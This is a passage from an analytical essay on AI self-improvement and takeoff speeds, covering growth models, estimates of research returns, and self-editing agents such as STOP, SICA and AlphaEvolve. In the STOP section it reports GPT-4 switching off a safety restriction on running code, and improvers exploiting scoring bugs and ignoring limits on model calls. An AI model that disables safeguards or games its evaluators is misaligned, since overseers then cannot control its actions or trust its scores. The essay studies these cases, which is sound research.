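| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |

With the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, the fourth doubling alone would take almost seven years.

A lower λ means that AI researchers working in parallel get in one another's way more. For a given r above 1, this makes growth accelerate more slowly, but the threshold for an explosion stays at r = 1. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses defaults of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which give an r of 1.25. Each doubling then takes 0.95 times as long as the last, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes 18.5 times as long as the first. With the same r and λ = 1, the series would take only 7.7 times as long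 as the first doubling.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson had already included research feedback in a larger model, published in 2023 by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The model extends work by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later used a similar growth model. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. It weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020.

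The calculation estimates how long effective compute would take to grow enough to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess was that it would need to grow by a factor of 10,000. Its growth rate combines the growth of spending on training, computing power per dollar and software efficiency. In one illustration, these grow at continuous rates of 30%, 40% and 40% a year, so effective compute grows at 110% a year and takes a little over eight years to increase that much. The full simulation, which also lets spending rise and lets AI take over more of the research as it improves, gave a median of three years.

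Three years is too long for a hard takeoff, but the gains in the simulation accelerate. In most runs, computers could run ten billion human-level AIs less than two years after the first one. Davidson also restated Christiano's definition of takeoff as the ratio between one doubling time of world output and the next. His best guess was that a couple of doublings would each come three or four times as quickly as the one before. The five doublings since 1913 had ratios below 2, and the four before them had ratios between 2 and 3.

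Davidson was very uncertain about the distance. Today's AI can learn many tasks from feedback that arrives within seconds, but in some jobs it takes months to find out whether a decision was good. If human-level AI has to learn from such slow feedback, the distance could exceed a factor of 100,000. At the other extreme, the first AI able to do 20% of tasks might need only a little more training to do the rest. The three-year median depends heavily on both his guess at the distance and the returns to research.

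The model can also produce acceleration even if r for software is not above 1. Spending and chips both grow in the model, so research effort can rise faster than software efficiency. A software intelligence explosion would have to occur without growth in spending or chips, so whether one is possible depends much more on r.

### Measuring the returns to software research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure r for several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. They measured effort by the number of tests per day. They measured progress by converting each gain in Elo rating into the extra computing power that would have produced it, counting about 99 points as a doubling of computing power.

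Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, while testing grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the research equation to 255 measurements gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates is reliable only when effort and efficiency are both growing steadily. Here it made r almost three times too high, which would predict explosive growth (r above 1) instead of slowing gains (r below 1).

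For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in each one.

| Field | Period | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1948–2014 | research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if effort has some effect |
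| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

For the four fields with author counts, the ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints, reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

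All four central estimates based on author counts are above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate. Any of them could contain an error like the one in the quick estimate for chess, and no finer data exists that would reveal it. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has some of the weakest support. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of how fast the solvers improved. They took another paper's finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

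The economy-wide figure is shaky too. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data amount to only about three independent observations for separating β from λ. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out at the usual significance level that the measured effort had no effect on productivity. If it had none, a thirtyfold rise in effort would not be evidence that ideas get harder to find. For chess, they did find statistically significant evidence that more testing brought faster progress.

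The main weakness of the other software estimates is that they use headcount to measure research effort. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, so an r of 1.4 implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. Erdil and colleagues counted only papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the neural-network approach that was then taking over the field. A count of everyone working on computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r. The estimate would also be higher if newcomers were less productive than existing researchers, because effort would then have grown more slowly than headcount.

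Growth in computing power, by contrast, makes headcount-based estimates of the return to research labour too high. Researchers had more computing power every year, and these estimates attribute any progress from more or larger experiments to the researchers alone. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes that computing power makes up about two thirds of research input. On that assumption, the return to research labour alone is about a third of the headcount estimate, and so below 1. The essay proposes randomly assigning computing budgets to research projects to measure the effect of computing power directly.

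Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess result the most weight because its data are best, and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion. It concludes that the existing data do not strongly support an explosion from software alone. Eth and Davidson instead started from computer vision, which is closer to modern AI research. Their choice is reasonable, but it relies on a single growth rate rather than a detailed record like the one for chess.

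Eth and Davidson then adjusted the vision estimate of 1.4 upwards because it covers only training efficiency. It leaves out better scaffolds, other improvements made after training, and techniques that let a model run faster, which they thought might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture, might raise it by another factor of two. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though Forethought warns that both may be too high.

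Eth and Davidson's last adjustment lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains all came while computing power was growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. They expected AI researchers to get around part of the shortage by designing better experiments and running smaller ones, but had no measurement of how much this would help.

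That range leaves most of the takeoff dispute open. Suppose again that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and a thousandfold gain takes 85 years. If r is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into three and a half months. Eth and Davidson considered an explosion "at least decently likely". Their figures make it a serious possibility, but the factors that move r above or below the threshold are mostly judgements.

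### The limits of software efficiency

Even an r of 2 cannot last. A fixed stock of chips must have some limit to what it can do, and at that limit r is zero because further research achieves nothing. Before reaching zero, r has to fall below 1, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson saw no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and are unlikely to be the most intelligent species possible. The first AI to automate research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that better methods could greatly reduce the computation needed.

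Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the room for improvement after AI has fully automated AI research at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The range is wide because the limit is poorly understood. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

A distant limit does not guarantee a large explosion, because r may drop below 1 long before S reaches that limit. Suppose λ is 1 and r falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain in efficiency, reaching zero at the limit.

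| r at the start | Total gain possible | Gain before growth starts to slow | Peak growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | millionfold | 10-fold | 1.2 times |
| 1.2 | ten-quadrillion-fold | about 460-fold | 1.7 times |
| 2 | millionfold | 1,000-fold | 8 times |
| 2 | ten-quadrillion-fold | 100-million-fold | about 285 times |

In the first row, the model meets the condition for an explosion, but growth never exceeds its starting rate by more than about a quarter. Only the last row resembles the runaway process that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind. The real path of r may be quite different. It could stay high until close to the limit, which would make the explosion larger, or fall sharply as soon as researchers run out of easy improvements.

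People might notice the initial jump in the speed of progress more than any later acceleration. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that handing research over to AI would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. This jump comes from the number of AI researchers and does not require r to be above 1. If the jump cut software's first doubling time to a month and r were only 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months. The next thirtyfold gain would take almost four years.

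## The first agents that edit their own scaffold, 2023 to April 2025

Growth models estimate how fast self-improvement might proceed, but they don't explain how a program could tell a good change to its own code from a bad one. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the strictest test: the program should change itself only after proving that the change will help. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

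A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the machine's task, such as steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, surroundings and utility, which is typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life. It then generates replacement code, paired with an attempted proof that switching to that code now has higher utility than not switching. When a proof succeeds, the machine runs the replacement code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

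If a Gödel machine doesn't switch to new code, it keeps searching and might find something better later. A proof that it should switch therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the search would produce. The proof also covers how the change affects every later change, which no test score can do. It guarantees that each change helps, but the changes could still be small and rare, so even a working Gödel machine might improve very slowly.

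The design is impractical because useful proofs are hard to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer programs less. Under one rule he suggests, a program of 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 50, would get 1/50²⁰ of the time, so the search would take about 10³⁴ times as long as running that program alone. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after the original searcher had found a proof that the replacement would help.

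Some of these proofs should be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth a moment's work. Proving that a new prompt will help a language model repair more bugs would be harder, because it would need axioms about how billions of weights respond to bug reports, and nobody has written those axioms yet. Some helpful changes may have no proof, since Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replied that in such cases "humans cannot do much either", but engineers routinely adopt unproven changes after testing them.

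The self-editing agents built since 2023 do the same. They make a change, run the result on sample tasks, and use the scores to decide what to build on. *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which introduced one such agent in May 2025, says it is "impossible in practice" to prove that most changes help. Testing is far easier than proof, but it can also favour a change that scored well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test.

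### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built their loop around a short program that they called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. Its score is then the average result it achieves on sample tasks. Each round follows the rule

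Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, û is the score for improvers and L is the frozen language model. The old improver appears twice on the right because it is revising its own code.

The main task was to find a hidden rule in strings of ten binary digits. Each string had a label that depended on whether certain hidden positions contained an odd number of ones, and a few labels were wrong. Using GPT-4, the original improver produced programs that labelled about 61% of new strings correctly. Average accuracy over five runs rose during the next one to three rounds, but not every run improved in every round. An improver that is better at finding hidden rules may not be better at rewriting improvers.

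Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, with the original on five new tasks. Both started from the same programs.

| Task | Original improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Hidden rule without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Splitting a network into two parts | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
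| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

This is good evidence that the loop had made a better improver, not just a better program for one task. But the evidence comes from only one improver, which the team chose because it had done well.

GPT-4 improved the improver mainly by adding search methods. Some versions kept a list of the best candidates and developed each one further, while others combined candidates to make new ones. Programmers have used such methods for decades, so GPT-4's training data probably included them. Applying them to a language model's output was newer, and some of GPT-4's designs resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after its training data ended in 2021. If most of the gains came from adapting known methods to a new purpose, they would stop once there were no more useful methods to adapt.

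When GPT-3.5, a weaker model, ran the loop, average performance fell, and only 12% of 25 runs gained 3% or more. The model's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some faulty improvers gave each line of a program a small chance of a random text replacement. This did little harm to the short programs in the task but damaged the improver's own longer code. Others returned every program unchanged, so the loop could make no further progress. Mixtral, a model with publicly available weights, also made its improver worse, though more gradually.

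GPT-3.5 started ahead, at 65% to GPT-4's 61%, so the starting score did not predict which model's loop would work. GPT-3.5's decline looks like the fizzle in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, but GPT-4's gains over a few rounds are not enough to establish the opposite case, an explosion.

Zelikman and colleagues also reported that a bug in one version of the scoring code let the loop find programs with an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. When the team did not enforce limits on the number of model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the improver selected them. GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction on running code in 0.42% of 10,000 separate attempts to improve the original improver, usually with a comment about efficiency.

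Zelikman and colleagues did not consider the system full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed. They also did not think its scaffolds were better than the best ones experts had written by hand.

### From a fixed designer to SICA

The improvers in STOP worked on small algorithmic puzzles. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, or ADAS (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), had AI design whole agents. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 wrote agents that ran on GPT-3.5, tested each one, and added it to an archive that it consulted before writing the next. Its best agent scored 53.4% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 39.0% for the best human design. On graduate-level science questions the lead was only 34.6% to 31.6%, within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 did not know enough science for a better scaffold to help.

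ADAS automated the design of agents, but the meta agent that wrote them stayed the same however good they became, so ADAS was not self-improving. Hu and colleagues left improving the meta agent for future work.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison removed the separate designer in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). Their agent, SICA, repairs software and also edits its own Python code. Its gains might compound because the two jobs need similar skills. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a change that helps an agent inspect code. The agent can then more easily find both the cause of a user's bug and the part of its own code that it should change next.

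SICA started with tools for opening, closing and overwriting files, running commands and doing arithmetic. It could pass parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own instructions. A separate model call, the overseer, ran every 30 seconds by default to check whether an agent was stuck or had drifted from its task. The overseer could stop the agent. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a sub-agent for hard reasoning used o3-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering.

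In each round, SICA's latest version is tested on a set of benchmarks, and its code and results are saved in an archive. The best version so far then studies the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code, which becomes the next version. In one recorded round, a sub-agent compared earlier versions and looked at their worst failures, with advice from a reasoning model. A coding sub-agent wrote the change the first sub-agent recommended and fixed the bugs, and another sub-agent tested the result. The edit took about ten minutes, though Robeyns and colleagues say an edit can take around an hour.

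"Best" means highest utility, which for each problem is

U = 0.5·score + 0.25·(1 − cost/$10) + 0.25·(1 − time/300 seconds)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither bracket can fall below zero. If an agent reaches the 300-second limit, the system stops it and halves its utility for that problem. An agent that solves a problem in two minutes for $2 gets a utility of 0.85, and one that fails in the same time and at the same cost gets 0.35. An agent that gave up instantly at no cost would get 0.5, more than one that tried and failed. The formula could have favoured agents that gave up early on hard problems, but there is little sign that it did, because average time and cost fell only slightly during the run.

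Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model calls. Most of that probably went on testing. Each version cost about $2 per problem to test, on well over a hundred problems, while the model calls in the recorded edit cost about $6 in total.

### What the SICA scores support

Two of the four benchmarks were public. Robeyns and colleagues used a fixed random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. They also used 50 questions from LiveCodeBench, which resembles a programming contest. They built the other two benchmarks themselves. In one, the agent must edit a file until it matches a target, and in the other, it must find where a program defines a given name.

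| Round | Edit | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (starting agent) | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% |
| 1 | editor that chooses how to make each change | 14% | 62% | 87% | 32% |
| 2 | quicker overwriting of files | 17% | 58% | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | editing only the lines that change | 22% | 64% | 82% | 33% |
| 4 | simpler tests for the editing code | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% |
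| 5 | tool that summarises code | 30% | 59% | 89% | 31% |
| 6 | tidying of the editor's inputs | 37% | 64% | 96% | 31% |
| 7 | checks on edited files | 33% | 58% | 92% | 35% |
| 8 | shorter reports of changes | 27% | 64% | 93% | 33% |
| 9 | tool that locates names in code | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% |
| 10 | better routing of editing tasks | 46% | 66% | 87% | 41% |
| 11 | special handling of large files | 44% | 70% | 89% | 43% |
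| 12 | locator combined with text search | 44% | 64% | 91% | 38% |
| 13 | shorter reports suited to the context | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% |
| 14 | locator that reads only relevant code | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% |
| 15 | not named | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% |

The headline result is the rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench Verified. With only 50 tasks, a large part of any change could be luck. If an agent's true success rate is p, its score on n tasks has a standard error of

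√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 50, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 14 points either way. The calculation is approximate for SICA, because several of its scores are impossible if each of the 50 tasks counts as either solved or unsolved. For example, a score of 17% would mean 8.5 solved tasks. The paper does not explain these fractions.

Bowyer, Aitchison (one of SICA's three creators) and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard methods usually give uncertainty ranges that are too narrow on small benchmarks. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, gives 9% to 30% for the starting agent and 39% to 66% for round 14, so the ranges do not overlap. The highest of sixteen noisy scores is probably somewhat too high, but luck alone is a poor explanation for a 36-point gap.

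The individual steps are much less certain. Two scores with errors of this size must differ by about 18 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. Only two of the 15 changes between rounds are that large, the rise of 20 points at round 9 and the rise of 26 at round 14. Both follow a dip to 27%, and they exceed the best earlier score by only 9 and 6 points. The fall of 17 points at round 13 narrowly misses the threshold.

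This test is probably too strict, because every version attempted the same 50 tasks. An unusually hard sample would lower all the scores together and have less effect on the differences between them. Calculating how much less would require the results for each task. However, making 15 comparisons increases the probability that at least one difference will appear significant by chance.

The edits are another reason to distrust the small steps. The score rose from 22% to 38% at round 4, when SICA had only simplified the tests for its editing code to make them easier to maintain. That change is unlikely to have helped it repair eight more bugs, so the jump was probably luck or a delayed benefit from the earlier editing tools.

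The gains in round 9 are easier to believe. SICA added a tool that uses the grammatical structure of Python code to find where a program defines a name. SICA's score for finding names rose from 33% to 40% that round and stayed higher in most later ones. A gain on SWE-bench Verified is plausible too, because an agent has to find faulty code before it can repair it.

SICA averaged about 18% on SWE-bench Verified over rounds 0 to 3, 33% over rounds 4 to 8, and 45% over rounds 9 to 15. Its score rose 30 points from the start to round 9, well beyond the sampling error, but did not measurably improve over the next six rounds. The dip at round 13 probably did no lasting damage. That version was slower and more expensive than the one before it and did worse on three of the four benchmarks, so it would not have been chosen to write the next edit.

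This looks more like gains running out than gains compounding, but the evidence is weak. The run was short, and noise could hide a slow further rise or even mild acceleration. Robeyns and colleagues also reported only one run of this kind, so nobody knows whether a second would have found the same tools or stopped at the same level.

Part of the rise may also reflect speed. At first SICA could edit a file only by rewriting the whole thing, which was slow, and the system stopped every attempt after five minutes. Better editing tools could have raised the score by letting the agent finish repairs it already knew how to make. That is a real improvement, but an engineer could have achieved it by giving the agent an ordinary editor at the start.

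The other benchmarks moved less. LiveCodeBench went from 65% to 71%, well within the sampling error, after falling as low as 54%. Contest problems depend more on devising an algorithm than on finding and editing files, so SICA's new tools helped less. File editing rose from 82% to 91%, but had already reached 92% by round 2. Finding names went from 35% to 40%, and Robeyns and colleagues blamed the low scores on faulty questions, some of which asked for code that was not installed. The average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70, and the average time fell from 130 seconds to 115.

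*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of SICA's method, using a different starting agent that already solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. The best version reached 50%, a gain within the sampling error. After 360 of the 800 planned evaluations, the run repeatedly failed because the agent's inputs had become too long for the model. Other methods and newer models have since done much better. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a system that solved 78.3% of the same tasks.

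The overlong inputs are a simple example of a self-editing loop hindering itself. *Gödel Agent* (2024), which introduced another early self-editing agent, raises the more general possibility that an agent could eventually lose the ability to understand all of its own code, and with it the ability to improve itself. Each edit can make the code more complex, and understanding it may then take exponentially more intelligence.

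### When the model already does the work

Robeyns and colleagues ran a second experiment on questions that need reasoning more than tools. They used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. SICA's additions included a geometry specialist, a separate checker for mathematical answers and an algebra calculator, but none produced more than a marginal gain.

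The starting agent averaged 76% across the two tests. On its own, o3-mini averages 83% at its "high" effort setting, with 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. The agent therefore started about seven points behind a model it could call, although the gap may partly reflect a different effort setting.

Robeyns and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that the model already did well, so the scaffold had little left to improve. The run records support this, since the main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini and made little use of the rest of the system.

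The second explanation is that some additions did harm. Developers had trained o3-mini to reason without this scaffold. Robeyns and colleagues suspected that crude steps meant to encourage reasoning, like those SICA added in rounds 4 and 6, interrupted the model's own chain of thought and lowered the score. They did not test this by removing the steps and running the questions again, so the small drops could also be noise. They suggested training models together with the scaffolds they will use, which would mean the loop changes the model's weights as well as its scaffold.

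On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the starting scaffold lacked quick ways to find and edit code, which SICA could add. The gain from editing only the scaffold therefore depends on what the model and its first scaffold can't already do well. GPT-3.5's failure in STOP suggests that stronger models write better edits, but they may also need those edits less.

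## AlphaEvolve and gains that return to the model's own training, May 2025 onward

SICA's edits improved its scaffold but did not change its models. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs. One program it improved helps train Gemini, so the gains indirectly reach the model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that this improvement cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

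To start a search, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, such as its running time. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few other good ones for inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. A Gemini model responds with an edit, written as lines to find and lines to replace them with. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the new program, stores the program with its scores, and repeats the process with another parent.

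The selection rule favours programs with high scores but keeps some variety, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that becomes useful several edits later. One search for a better way to multiply matrices took 15 edits to reach its final version. In the 2025 system, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer, better ones. The evaluator can start with small, easy tests and drop programs that fail them, which saves computing power for more promising programs.

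AlphaEvolve evolves other programs, while its own scaffold, the code that picks parents, builds prompts and runs tests, stays as Google's engineers wrote it. The one partial exception is that Gemini can suggest instructions for its own prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. The models are frozen during a search, so anything they gain from earlier attempts comes through the prompt.

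### The results inside Google

The 1% came from speeding up a kernel, a small program written to run fast on a particular kind of chip. This one multiplies matrices, the basic operation in a neural network. The chip splits a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. Google's experts had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and used half for the search and half for testing. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average.

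That 23% shrank to 1% because training involves much else. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of training time and becomes s times as fast, training time falls by

f·(1 − 1/s)

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut training time by 1%, which means the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, which leaves the spare processing power stranded. The new rule gives each available machine the score

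−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c and m are the shares of the machine's free processing power and free memory that the job would use. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other goals. A job that would use half of each gets −3. One that would use 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory gets −5.25, so the rule steers it towards a machine where it fits more evenly. After trying the rule on recent workloads in a simulator, Google deployed it everywhere and measured a recovery of 0.7% of its computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the launch announcement, added that the rule had already been in use for over a year.

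A third search sped up FlashAttention, a common routine for attention, the operation a model uses to relate the parts of a text to one another. The routine ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs ran 15% faster. These gains applied to running a trained model on graphics chips, not to training one. Lower running costs could free money for more searches, but Novikov and colleagues did not say whether AlphaEvolve uses this model.

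AlphaEvolve's contribution to chip design may have made no difference to the finished chip. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, but Google's ordinary design tools found the same saving at a later stage.

The training gain came from changing how the kernel divides up its arithmetic, which is otherwise the same. It did not come from AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

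### What a 1% saving does to the loop

Suppose that every round of the loop cuts training time by another 1%. After n rounds, training takes 0.99ⁿ of its original time. Halving the time, and so doubling efficiency, takes

n = ln 2 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 69 rounds

In one full feedback loop, Gemini finds a saving, Google uses it to train a new Gemini, and the new model runs the next search. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the loops take "on the order of months".

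| Saving per round | Rounds to double efficiency | With three-month rounds | With six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 17 years | 35 years |
| 5% | 14 | 3.5 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 7 | 21 months | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 4 | 1 year | 2 years |

At the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute for training, a 1% gain takes about a day and a half.

The saving doesn't make Gemini a better programmer either. The new rule leaves the kernel's mathematics unchanged, so a model trained with it should be about as capable as one trained without it. Google can finish a 90-day training run almost a day sooner, or use the saved time for about 1% more training. Only the extra training could make Gemini better at searching for programs, and 1% more is unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

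A constant 1% saving per round is also optimistic if the search keeps returning to the same kernel, because improving that kernel could save only about 5% in total. If each saving is a tenth smaller than the last, efficiency levels off about 11% above where it started. It doubles after 22 rounds if each saving is instead a tenth larger than the last.

### How the gains might compound

Searching many parts of the training process at once can yield more from each round. Twenty separate savings of 1% would cut training time by 18%, and four such rounds would more than double efficiency. Engineers can also start using a better kernel or scheduler between training runs, without waiting for a new model. But more savings per round only make the loop faster. For gains to compound, each new model has to be better at finding further savings, by enough to make up for the easy ones being gone.

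There is some evidence that searches work better with better models. In an ablation study, Novikov and colleagues removed one component of AlphaEvolve at a time and tested the system on two mathematical tasks: multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, known as the kissing number problem.

| Missing component | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Tasks |
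|---|---|---|
| Evolution | gave the model the same starting program every time | both |
| Background in the prompt | left out information about the specific problem | both |
| Evolving instructions | kept the prompt's instructions fixed | matrices |
| Editing the whole file | changed only the function that measures error | matrices |
| Mixture of strong and weak models | used a single small model | matrices |

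Every removal made the results worse, and Novikov and colleagues describe each component's contribution as significant. They show the differences as curves averaged over three runs but give no figure for any component. They also ran no ablations on the kernel or the scheduler, where the effects could be different. If the finding in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) holds widely, the model and the evaluator deserve more of the credit than the evolutionary search does.

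The ablation that varied the language models is the most relevant to takeoff. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of model outputs and did not benefit from larger models, while AlphaEvolve can work with thousands and benefits from the strongest models. A better model can therefore improve the search, but it is unclear how much the next Gemini would add, because the ablation only compared a mixture of models with one small model.

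Novikov and colleagues suggest a stronger form of feedback. AlphaEvolve can find solutions that Gemini would not find by answering the same question many times. Google could use distillation, which here means training the next Gemini to produce solutions of that quality directly, so that the next search would start with a better model. A faster kernel only lowers the model's cost, but distillation would also improve its skill. They present this as a natural next step and report no experiment.

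The engineers' time saved may also matter more than the 1%. Automated search tuned the kernel in days, a job that would have taken experts several months according to the paper, or weeks according to the launch announcement. If the true figures were three months and three days, this one step became about thirty times faster. Research as a whole speeds up much less because the other steps still take as long as before, which is also why a 23% faster kernel made training only 1% faster.

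### Why everything depends on the evaluator

AlphaEvolve can work even when Gemini's suggestions are unreliable, because the evaluator discards the bad ones. The evaluator itself has to be reliable, because a search through thousands of attempts is likely to exploit any flaw in the scoring, as STOP did. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 account of AlphaEvolve, compares the evaluator to fitness in natural selection and notes that the user typically provides it.

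Google's successes came where the evaluator was unusually good. The new tiling rule could slow the kernel but not make its output wrong. The scheduling rule only ranked machines that could already run the job. For FlashAttention, AlphaEvolve compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, used an even stricter check, in which software verifies correctness mathematically. This check restores some of the certainty of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but only about whether an algorithm is correct.

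Much of AI research has no evaluator this good. Changes to a model's architecture or training data are easy to test on a small model, but the gains may vanish in a large one. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to test one candidate. A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would use 21.6 million chip-hours, more than 200,000 times as much, so nobody could test thousands of candidates at that scale.

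Other judgements are hard to score even with a large budget, such as which problem is worth a year's work, whether a surprising result is real, and whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. AlphaEvolve can ask a model to grade qualities such as a program's simplicity, but its developers had not optimised it for this, and a search could find programs that get high grades without having those qualities. The developers call the need for an automated evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation, and give the natural sciences as an example, since computers can simulate or automate only some experiments there.

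Writing the evaluator can take a lot of human work. Experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). If people have to do this for every new problem, the loop can spread to the rest of AI research only as fast as they can write evaluators. AI could write more of them, but a person or an AI system would then have to check them.

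### The record in 2026

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reviewed what the system had done since. The review gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the public record does not show whether later savings were larger or smaller than the first 1%. By then, Google regularly used AlphaEvolve to help design TPUs. In two days, the system had also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Neural network components, artificial training data and safety measures for advanced models are closer to the core of AI research than kernels are. The review mentioned progress on all three but gave no measurements.

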